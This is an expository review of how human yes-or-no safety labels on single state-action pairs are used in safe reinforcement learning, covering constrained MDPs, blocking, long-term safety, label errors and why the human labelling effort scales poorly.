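# Human safety labels on individual state-action pairs in reinforcement learning, and why they scale poorly

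## Safety labels on single actions: what they are and why they appeal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It suits problems where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where everyone knows what winning means but the program has to find out how to win. Because the program learns by making mistakes, one that is learning to steer a car or a robot may have to cause damage before it learns to avoid it.

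One remedy is to have a person judge whether a single action is safe in a given situation. The person's yes-or-no answer is a safety label. These labels are quick to give and very precise, but the labeling work grows fast because a realistic task contains far more situations than anyone can look at.

### A cleaning robot near a staircase

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses the example of a robot that learns to vacuum a house. The robot should clean as much floor as it can in the time available without rolling off the staircase, driving over electrical cords or sucking up the owner's belongings.

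The program that controls the robot is the agent, and the house is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, the situation as measured by its sensors, perhaps a camera image together with the robot's position and speed. It then picks an action a, such as rolling forward, turning left or staying put. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, here the amount of dirt it has just picked up. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. One run of the robot, also called an episode, produces a trajectory, which is the sequence (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on.

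The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- the set of possible states;
- the set of possible actions;
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- the reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain whatever matters for what happens next. If the robot's speed decides whether it can stop before the edge, speed belongs in the state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

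That sum has no term for the stairs. The designer could subtract points for a fall, but would then have to decide how many square metres of clean carpet would offset one fall.

### From labels to a cost function

A safety label applies to a state and an action together. A robot can safely roll forward in the middle of the living room but not at the top of the stairs, though it is safe there if it turns away. Bennett and colleagues represent the label as a function f(s, a) that equals +1 if action a is safe in state s and −1 if it is not. The agent does not know this function, and a person supplies its value for one pair at a time.

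Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning expect the same information in the form of a cost function c(s, a), which here equals 1 for an unsafe pair and 0 for a safe one (so c = (1 − f)/2). Adding a cost function and a limit d to an MDP gives a constrained MDP. The agent still maximises its expected reward, but only among policies for which

the expected value of c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … is at most d.

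This keeps safety separate from the task, so no one has to decide how much cleaned carpet would make up for a fall. The limit still has to be chosen carefully. Without discounting (γ = 1), the sum is the average number of unsafe actions per run. A limit of 0 then rules out unsafe actions, while a limit of 0.1 permits an average of one in every ten runs, which may be acceptable for bumping into chair legs but not for falling down stairs. Researchers use both zero and nonzero limits. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) set the limit to zero in seven of their benchmark tasks and to 35 or 40 in four others.

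Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez make a related distinction between cumulative constraints, such as an electric car's total energy use before the next charging station, and instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. The staircase example needs an instantaneous constraint. The constraint is also implicit, in their terms, because no formula over camera pixels identifies "about to fall". The system therefore has to learn a function that checks each state-action pair, and safety labels are the natural training data for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the task this way, with an unknown cost function and a learned estimate that should impose the same constraint as the true function.

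### When the person judges

The earliest a person can label an action is before the agent takes it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks it. The environment has to be slow enough for a human to keep up, which excludes many real tasks.

A person can also respond just after the action, or while it is going wrong. A plus or minus on the agent's last action is usually called *binary critique*, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says it is popular because a non-expert needs only two buttons to give it. Taking over from the agent provides similar information. In HG-DAgger, a training method that *OHP-RL* (2026) describes, a person takes control when the robot's behaviour turns unsafe, which marks what the robot was doing as something to avoid.

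The last option is to request labels after the episode ends. Bennett and colleagues prefer this because a robot may have to act in real time with nobody at hand. Their agent can request labels only for states it has already observed, because nobody can list in advance every image its camera might record. But it can request labels for actions it did not take in those states. If the robot reached the top of the stairs and turned round, its owner can still say that evening whether rolling forward would have been safe, so the label can come before an accident happens.

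It also matters who decides when a label is given. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this with 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop. The participants sorted crates while a robot carried crates around them, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could open the question whenever they liked, and the other was asked after every third crate.

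The prompted group gave more labels than the other group, 9.2 on average against 5.2, with no measurable extra effort. But 93 percent of the prompted group's labels were positive, against 78 percent, and its labels matched less well how safe people said they felt in a questionnaire afterwards. The design may explain part of this. The prompt arrived just as the robot had finished a delivery, and an automatic stop prevented every collision, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". The experiment also didn't train a robot on the labels. The results are still a reason to let people object at the moment something alarms them.

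### What a label can prevent

The most direct use of a label is to block the action. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this in a small grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the human withholds the action from the environment. The agent stays in the same square, receives a reward of −200 or lower, and chooses again. Saunders and colleagues instead replace the dangerous action with a safe one, and also add a penalty. Both methods prevent the harm from ever occurring, but only if the person recognises the danger in time. A slow robot can stop at the edge of the stairs, but for a heavy vehicle at speed, the last safe moment may have passed well before anything looks wrong.

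A label can also be used only to lower the reward, without blocking the action. The agent then carries out the unsafe action, receives the penalty and becomes less likely to repeat it. This can reduce later accidents but cannot prevent the first, since an agent without prior knowledge has to try an action, or one like it, to find out that it is bad. Abel and colleagues compared penalties with blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, to which they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. A short program stood in for the human and blocked every action that would have broken the limit. By the end of 400,000 actions, an agent with the penalty alone scored almost as well as the agent with blocking, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse.

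Penalties also let an agent trade safety for task reward, which the constrained MDP was meant to prevent. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a user marked steps in a driving task as good (new track covered), unsafe (on the grass or kerb) or neutral, and the system converted these marks into rewards of 10, −1 and 0. With these rewards, an agent that takes nine unsafe steps to get one good one still gains 1 in total.

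The remaining use of the labels is to train a cost function. Chirra and colleagues alternate between two stages. First, the agent acts and an evaluator labels some of what it did. Then a classifier learns the cost function from the labels, and a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm uses that function to improve the policy. The classifier also predicts whether unlabelled pairs are safe, so labels from one staircase can help steer the agent away from another. The method offers no protection before the labels come in, unless the agent takes only actions already known to be safe.

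A cost function learned from labels on one agent's actions can also be used to train another agent. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function from step-by-step labels on a simple simulated robot, then used it, with no further labels, to train a four-legged robot on the same navigation task. The four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, under the limit of 40, and its return was 1.20, compared with 1.45 for a robot trained with the true cost function. A script supplied the labels, so the result shows what is possible with accurate labels, but not how accurate a person's labels would be.

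### Why label single actions at all

The strongest attraction of these labels is that nobody has to write down what "safe" means. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action only as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. An overseer can tolerate a car that drives slowly while it learns but not one that hits a pedestrian, and needs no theory to tell the two apart. Written definitions quickly become difficult. Chirra and colleagues point out that a cost function for a self-driving car would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and similar manoeuvres, while accounting for every other road user. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the same reason for replacing expert-designed costs at each time step with people's yes-or-no verdicts on behaviour.

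The literature usually assumes that people also find it easier to answer yes or no than to give a number, but there is less evidence for this than the frequency of the claim suggests. Chirra and colleagues state that numerical feedback is less consistent, and cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). That paper reported that people found comparing two video clips easier than giving absolute scores in some domains, but it did not test yes-or-no labels. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) directly compared binary labels and scores, using two groups of crowdworkers and a robot task. People who gave scores were less consistent when they labelled the same data again. However, the scores helped learning when the system handled them properly, so consistency is an advantage of binary labels, but not a decisive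 one.

How easy it is to label an action also depends on the task. Anyone can see that a robot vacuum should not roll forward at the top of a staircase, but few people could say whether a particular set of joint movements is right for a simulated creature with many limbs. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives this difficulty as a reason to ask people to compare longer stretches of behaviour instead.

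When people can judge a single action, a label on it also shows the agent exactly which choice was unsafe. Suppose the owner reports only that this morning's cleaning was unsafe. The agent made thousands of choices that morning and has to work out which of them were responsible, a difficulty known as credit assignment. A label on the pair (top of the stairs, roll forward) removes that difficulty. Chirra and colleagues prove a version of this for their own method, which can wrongly class safe actions as unsafe when they occur near unsafe ones. Given enough accurate feedback, this error is guaranteed to vanish only when each label covers a single step. A label on a single action also doesn't depend on the rest of the run, so a person can give it before the agent acts and block the action if it is unsafe.

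Most human feedback in reinforcement learning takes forms other than safety labels on single actions. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) arrange feedback by the span of time it covers, from one state-action pair through segments and episodes to the agent's overall behaviour. They also separate absolute judgements from relative ones. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses relative judgements, in which people choose the more harmless of two trajectories. The agent can learn from this which trajectory was better, but not whether either was acceptable, because people choose one even if the robot fell downstairs in both.

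Longer spans also have advantages. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips of one to two seconds nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips were considerably more helpful for learning. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, uses comparisons of whole runs because judging every control action is too laborious. By contrast, *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes comparisons of single states as easy to collect (one frame of a game instead of a full video) and richer as a training signal. The two positions are compatible, because labelling one action takes very little effort but a task requires many labels.

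Abel and colleagues describe a table of forbidden state-action pairs that grows each time the human blocks something new. In a small enough world, the table is complete after the agent has attempted every catastrophic action once, and the human can then "retire". For a robot that sees a house through a camera, the table is never complete, because moving a chair, drawing the curtains or leaving a toy on the landing puts the robot in a new state that the table doesn't cover. Someone has to keep watching, and Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, say that this leads to fatigue, delay and high cost, which together limit how long and how widely a robot can train.

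## What one label can tell the agent, and where labels go wrong

A "safe" label can mean that the action does no harm when the agent takes it (immediate safety), or that the action also leaves the agent able to avoid harm afterwards (long-term safety). The two nearly always agree for a slow robot in the middle of a room, but for anything with momentum, an action can be immediately safe without being safe in the long term.

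*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action. The paper uses this example to challenge Bennett and colleagues' assumption that every state has a known safe action. A person labelling the car's options would have to mark braking, steering and accelerating all unsafe. Those labels give the agent no hint of what to do differently, because the mistake came earlier.

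Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall too wide to steer around. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 48 metres to stop. At 40 metres, the crash is already unavoidable, though still more than a second away. Someone labelling immediate safety will approve of driving on almost until impact, while someone labelling long-term safety has to object before the car comes within 48 metres, when nothing looks wrong.

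*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it ends in an unsafe state. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state viable if some policy starting there stays safe forever. An action is therefore safe in the long term if it does no harm now and leads to a viable state. To judge this, a person has to look ahead by the longest time that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the accident. In the car example, full braking delays the accident by at most 3.5 seconds, or 35 steps for an agent that decides ten times a second.

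### Locally avoidable catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. In their version of the video game Pong, the paddle must stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen, and it can do so by moving up at the last moment. But it is often too late to avoid losing a point when the ball is about to pass the paddle, and the critical error may have occurred hundreds of frames earlier.

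Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so their overseer only had to recognise the danger and supply an action that averts it, without being good at the games. To label the move that eventually loses a point, a person would have to predict where the ball will go and whether the paddle can get there in time, which takes much of the skill the agent is supposed to learn. Some catastrophes in driving are locally avoidable and others are not, and Saunders and colleagues expect human blocking to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

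### Calculating long-term safety from immediate labels

Another option is to ask people only about immediate safety and have the algorithm look ahead. Wachi and colleagues do this with an algorithm called LoBiSaRL (Long-term Binary-feedback Safe RL). They write g(s, a) = 1 for a safe pair and 0 for an unsafe one, and distinguish two constraints. The instantaneous constraint covers only the present step t:

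Pr{g(s_t, a_t) = 1} ≥ 1 − δ.

The long-term constraint covers every step until the episode ends at step T:

Pr{g(s_τ, a_τ) = 1 for all τ from t to T} ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is a small accepted risk. An agent that satisfies only the instantaneous constraint can reach an irrecoverable state without ever violating that constraint. Small risks also accumulate. If each of 50 steps carries an independent 1 percent risk of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent.

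LoBiSaRL estimates safety with a generalized linear model. Each state-action pair has known features φ(s, a), such as speed and distance to the wall. A weighted sum of these features gives a safety score f(s, a), and an increasing function μ converts the score into a probability that the pair is safe. With μ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), this is logistic regression. The agent estimates the weights from the labels, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the estimated score. The margin is larger for pairs unlike those already labelled. With high probability, the resulting pessimistic score ℓ(s, a) does not exceed the true one. While labels are few, the agent can instead start from the score at the beginning of the episode and subtract the most it could have changed since then.

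Predicting the future takes two more assumptions. One is Lipschitz continuity, which here means that a small change in the state or action can change the features, and so the safety score, only by a limited amount. The other is that the designer knows a conservative policy under which the state changes little at each step, such as driving at a low constant speed. The further the agent's action departs from the conservative one, the further the state may move. If x_t is the largest departure allowed at step t, the safety score can fall by the end of the episode by at most

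F = L₁[L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t + L₃(x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T],

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are constants that follow from the assumptions. The term L₂(T − t) is the drift that even the conservative policy cannot prevent. The other terms are the price of acting more boldly.

The long-term guarantee requires ℓ(s_t, a_t) − F ≥ z, where z is the score at which the probability of safety is 1 − δ. Before acting, the agent checks a minimum version of this test, which assumes it will follow the conservative policy from the next step on. If its preferred action fails, it takes the nearest action that passes. Training also penalises bold behaviour more heavily when the safety margin is small.

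Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 squares. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and the agent moved in its intended direction 80 percent of the time. The table gives average results, with reward scaled so that an agent that ignores safety scores 1.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
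| Linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Instantaneous constraint only | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about 12 percent. The grids favoured the algorithm, because Wachi and colleagues generated the safety functions from a generalized linear model, which made the algorithm's main assumption true by construction. The drift term also grows with every remaining step, so in a long episode the agent may need a very large safety margin even if it always drives slowly.

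A more direct way to look ahead is to predict whether the agent could still return to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) checks whether a backup controller could return the agent to a region known to be safe within N steps. The check needs a good model of the environment, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to N.

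### One observation, two correct labels

A state-action pair can have more than one correct label when the agent's sensors register two different situations as the same state. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. The car has no way to represent an ambulance, so on a real road it records the same state whether or not one is present. A person can see the ambulance and correctly labels "keep driving" unsafe when it is there and safe when it is not. The agent therefore receives contradictory labels for the same state and action.

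Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent. One "unacceptable" label therefore proves a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out. If an ambulance makes driving on unacceptable in 1 percent of those situations, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 independent labels will all be "acceptable". Averaging the labels doesn't help much, because driving on would still be rated about 99 percent safe.

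Demonstrations add another source of error. If a person drives the car instead of judging it, the agent can only compare the person's actions with its own, and a difference need not be a mistake because both actions may be fine. (Labels on whole stretches of behaviour bring noise of their own, since they can cover safe and unsafe steps together.)

To clean the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method for estimating the truth from unreliable answers:

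1. Average the labels for each state to get a first guess at whether it is a blind spot.
2. From these guesses, estimate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe states each produce an "unacceptable" label.
3. Use these rates to reweight the labels and revise the guesses, then repeat from step 2 until the results settle.

When the person judges the agent's own actions, the researchers also fix in advance the rate of "unacceptable" labels in safe states at zero. They then train a classifier on the cleaned labels to find blind spots in states nobody has labelled. This can work only if the missing information correlates with something the agent does observe, such as the size or colour of a vehicle.

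They tested the method on a version of the game Catcher in which some falling fruits are bad and the agent cannot tell which. A program labelled actions in place of a human. Its strict version accepted only the best action, and its lenient version rejected only the more serious mistakes. The table shows F1 scores for states outside the labelled data. An F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots found, and a perfect score is 1.

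| Type of feedback | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions only compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, differing actions judged | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, actions only compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The choice of states mattered more than the noise in the labels. Randomly chosen states gave the best scores, but as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, people don't give feedback that way. Demonstrations did badly with the lenient program because a good player avoids bad fruit, so the data contained little about the dangerous states near it. Corrections covered those states because the agent went there itself.

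A second test used the game FlappyBird, where the agent asked for help whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. With the lenient program, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. Training the classifier on corrections raised the score to −125, with the agent asking for help at 14 percent of steps. Training it on judged demonstrations gave −373, worse than never asking, because the classifier marked the opening states as safe and the agent flew into danger without asking for help. Cleaned labels can prevent many serious errors, but the best result here was still far below that of constant help.

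### How accurate and how fast people are

A program that stands in for a human answers instantly and consistently. Tests with real people are less common than one might expect. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods published from 2012 to 2024 that learn from human preferences. The review found that fewer than half of the methods had been tested with anyone other than the researchers.

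The most direct evidence on yes-or-no labels for single actions comes from *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020). Twenty students with no machine learning experience helped an agent learn Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers explained the best strategy beforehand. Ten participants judged the agent's last action, and ten recommended its next one. Each had half a second per step, adjustable during the run. The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the judgements.

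Bignold and colleagues suspect that lateness explains most of the gap. A late recommendation is usually still right, because the best action in Mountain Car tends to stay the same from one state to the next, but a late judgement applies to a different action, because an untrained agent picks its actions almost at random. The participants judged whether actions were good rather than safe, but a late safety label would go wrong in the same way. The participants also leaned towards approval, with 66 percent of their judgements positive on average.

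In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), most participants said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or more per action to label every action correctly. Reaction time alone delays feedback by about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, according to MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have taken between 6 and 24 more actions by the time a label arrived. They therefore assign each label to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. But the delay varies with the person's concentration and the difficulty of the situation, according to *DQN-TAMER* (2018), and an algorithm that treats late feedback as immediate can learn worse than it would with no feedback.

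Noticing a mistake can take much longer than reacting to it. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it making a mistake. For errors in the first step of the task, they responded an average of 5.1 seconds after the action began, which includes the time before the mistake became visible. That is too slow for the car and the wall, where at most 3.5 seconds pass between the last safe moment and the crash.

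People also wait on purpose. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise a simulated car and take over when it went wrong. Some saw the car slowly drifting into a mistake and waited to see if it would recover. Others took over too late to prevent a crash. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

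An intervention may not be a judgment of the action just before it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot over about 200,000 steps. By the researchers' measure, the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't, but people stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed. These participants were helping a robot finish its task, and they may well react faster to danger than they did here. Still, an algorithm that marks only the last action before a takeover as unsafe will often mark the wrong one.

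Silence is also an unreliable sign of approval. Four of the 48 people who completed the crate-sorting experiment by Coroiu and colleagues never gave any feedback. Zhu and colleagues tested an algorithm that treats the absence of an intervention as approval, except in the 30 steps before a takeover. On a simulated highway, every run ended in a crash or with the car leaving the road. Their own method asks the experts afterwards to rate how late each intervention came, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed", and uses the ratings to estimate the penalty for earlier actions. It reduced the failure rate to 34 percent, so people can apparently judge roughly how late they were even when they could not act sooner.

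### When the right label depends on the policy

Even a prompt and careful person may label the same action differently as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on certain squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. The workers rated the first step of that route against what they had come to expect. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been acceptable and −10.8 if it had been good.

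A safety label can depend on the policy for a better reason than shifting expectations. Suppose a robot vacuum is about to roll from a hallway onto the landing at the top of the stairs. There, it can turn back safely or roll forward and fall. Let p be the probability that the vacuum rolls forward under its policy, and suppose the owner accepts at most one fall in ten such visits.

- A well-trained robot always turns back, so p = 0 and rolling onto the landing is safe.
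- A half-trained robot rolls forward three times in ten, so p = 0.3 and the same action is unsafe.

Both labels are correct. But if the system permanently stores the half-trained robot's label, that robot will never clean the landing, even after it has learned to turn back. If the system copies the well-trained robot's label to a new robot, the new robot may fall.

One solution is to label an action safe if a safe continuation exists, even if the robot is unlikely to follow it. Rolling onto the landing is then safe for both robots. This works if a person or a reliable blocker will stop the half-trained robot at the edge, but not if the robot is on its own.

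The alternative is to treat each label as a comment on the current policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts two learning methods. TAMER assumes feedback depends only on the quality of the action, so it can keep learning from old labels. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues developed, treats feedback as a measure of how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and uses it to adjust the policy directly. COACH's assumption fits the way people rated the dog, but such labels go out of date as the robot learns, so the owner has to keep supplying new ones.

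## How the number of labels and the human hours grow

If a world is small enough, a person can label every state-action pair in advance. The full table has |S| × |A| entries, the number of states times the number of actions. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated car whose table is just about small enough. Eight sensors around the car each detect whether there is an obstacle at their position, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The car has nine possible speeds, from 1 to 5 metres per second, and five actions (accelerate, slow down, turn left, turn right or do nothing). The table therefore has 256 × 9 × 5 = 11,520 entries.

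In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per label on average. At that speed, a person could fill in the car's table in about 2.6 hours. But each additional yes-or-no sensor doubles the number of pairs. A car with twenty sensors, far fewer than the pixels in a camera image, has about 47 million pairs. Labelling them would take 437 days without a break, or more than five years of eight-hour working days.

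Leaving sensors out is a poor way to save labour, because one entry may then need two different labels, as with the unseen ambulance in the previous section. The car's table already has this problem, since its sensors detect an obstacle but not its distance. Better sensors would solve it but add more rows.

### Continuous states

Many states consist of continuous measurements, such as position and velocity, which have no natural list of values, so the usual solution is to divide each measurement into bins. For the Mountain Car task, Bignold and colleagues divided position and velocity into 20 bins each, which gives 20² = 400 states and, with three actions, 1,200 pairs. With n measurements, the same binning gives 20ⁿ states. The table below uses the same three actions and 0.8 seconds per label.

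| Measurements | State-action pairs | Labelling time without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 24,000 | 5.3 hours |
| 4 | 480,000 | 4.4 days |
| 6 | 192 million | 4.9 years |
| 8 | 76.8 billion | about 1,950 years |

This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Using 10 bins per measurement instead of 20 would cut the six-measurement task to about four weeks, but each bin would cover a wider range of situations. The car from the previous section, for example, needs 48 metres to stop. If the bins for its distance to the wall are 10 metres wide, the bin from 40 to 50 metres includes distances at which the car can still stop and distances at which it cannot, so no single label is right for the whole bin.

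The number of possible actions grows in the same way. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, test their method on a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. Even if each had only two settings, the hand would have about 16.8 million possible actions in every state.

When the states are images, the size of the full table is a poor guide to how much labelling a person would have to do. Agents that play Atari video games commonly take as input a stack of four greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits, but nearly all of these inputs look like static and will never appear on the screen.

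### Labelling only what the agent meets

An agent encounters at most one new state-action pair per step, however many pairs exist. If people label only the pairs it encounters, the amount of labelling work depends on how long the agent runs and how varied its experience is.

Mhammedi and Cohan run many copies of a simulation with random actions. When a copy fails, they replace it with a duplicate of the most successful surviving copy, breaking ties in favour of the less familiar state. When the robot hand had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, this search found its first successful run after an average of 26,797 steps, which a person could label in about six hours.

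The labelling time is hard to predict, though. In another task, where the hand has to carry a ball to a target, half of the 100 searches succeeded within about 70,000 steps, or 15 hours of labelling. The slowest took 8 million steps, or 74 days. These figures cover only the search for one successful run, and training a policy that succeeds reliably took far more steps.

Storing the labels saves work when the same pair comes up again. Bignold and colleagues point out that interactive methods usually discarded a person's advice after one use, so the person had to keep repeating it. But a robot with a camera, like the vacuum, rarely encounters exactly the same pair twice, so a stored label helps little unless the system can also apply it to similar states.

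The larger difficulty is that the agent's policy changes. As the agent becomes more competent, it reaches situations that labels collected early in training don't cover. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward past an obstacle. With a standard learning algorithm, the robot had few collisions at first, and then the number rose suddenly. The researchers attribute the low initial number to the robot not yet having learned to walk far enough to hit anything. Someone who labelled only its early steps would have seen almost no danger and missed the later collisions.

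Labelling can also change the policy directly. If the system blocks or penalises unsafe actions, the agent turns to actions that nobody has judged yet. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest several periods of human oversight, with new labels whenever the agent's behaviour starts to shift. In a closed environment, these periods may eventually end. Xu and colleagues measured how unfamiliar their agents' surroundings remained during training. Unfamiliarity fell to about zero in two small tasks with a fixed area, but their four-legged robot could always walk further and kept meeting new states.

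### The time-cost formula

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour for training a blocker, the classifier that takes over from the human overseer. The human's time is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the average time per label, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. An observation here is one state-action pair. The product ρ × N is the total number of labels.

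In Pong, with its forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, the values were t = 0.8 seconds, ρ = 166 and N = 120. The overseer therefore had to label 166 × 120 = 19,920 observations, which takes about 4.4 hours. Only 0.6 percent of them were catastrophic.

Both t and N were low because anyone can see whether a paddle is about to enter a zone, and a classifier can learn the zone from few examples. These reasons don't carry over to harder tasks. If each label took 1.5 to 3 seconds, as most participants in the EEG study from the previous section said they would need, the same work would take 8 to 17 hours. The overseer also doesn't know N in advance. The overseer learns that there are enough examples only when the classifier performs well on examples it was not trained on, and even then a new kind of danger may require more.

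The most variable factor is ρ. The Pong agent was a beginner and often moved towards the zone, so a new catastrophic example came along about every two minutes of labelling. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. At that rate, each new example costs 22 hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if the agent had been this careful from the start, the labelling would have taken

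0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 ≈ 110 days.

That is a lot of labelling for a classifier that only has to learn where the bottom of the screen is. Labelling takes longer when the agent is safer, because the person spends nearly all of the time confirming that safe actions are safe. The classifier also needs safe examples, but it has enough of them long before the person has labelled 120 catastrophic ones.

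Even an agent this careful can need a blocker, because one catastrophic attempt in 100,000 steps adds up to 1,000 attempts over a training run of 100 million steps. The agent may also have learned its caution in a similar but different environment, in which case its designers can't be sure that the caution will carry over.

### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

The formula assumes that the agent meets every kind of danger while the person is watching. In a large environment, reaching all of those dangers can be the slowest part of the process. Saunders and colleagues give the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms on each of three levels. In the first room alone, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door.

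Saunders and colleagues estimated in 2017 that if walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe, a person would have to oversee an agent for at least a year, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. A year is about 0.3 seconds per frame. At the 0.8 seconds per frame measured in Pong, the oversight would take two and a half years.

The estimate drew on *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), which introduced a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it. The estimate of 100 million frames was therefore a guess about the remaining rooms, and perhaps optimistic for the algorithms of the time.

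Later methods play the game much better, but they still need tens or hundreds of millions of frames. *Go-Explore* (2019) keeps an archive of promising situations and returns to them to explore further. Its fastest version also uses knowledge about the game, such as the current level. *TopoExplore* (2026), another exploration method, has a budget of 60 million frames per run, chosen to match what *Go-Explore* needed for the first level. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) cut the experience needed to beat the human baseline on all 57 games of a standard Atari collection from 78 billion frames to 390 million. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent that learns multi-step skills and plays a single copy of the game from start to finish. It beat the other agents they tested at *Montezuma's Revenge*,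 but not the human reference score.

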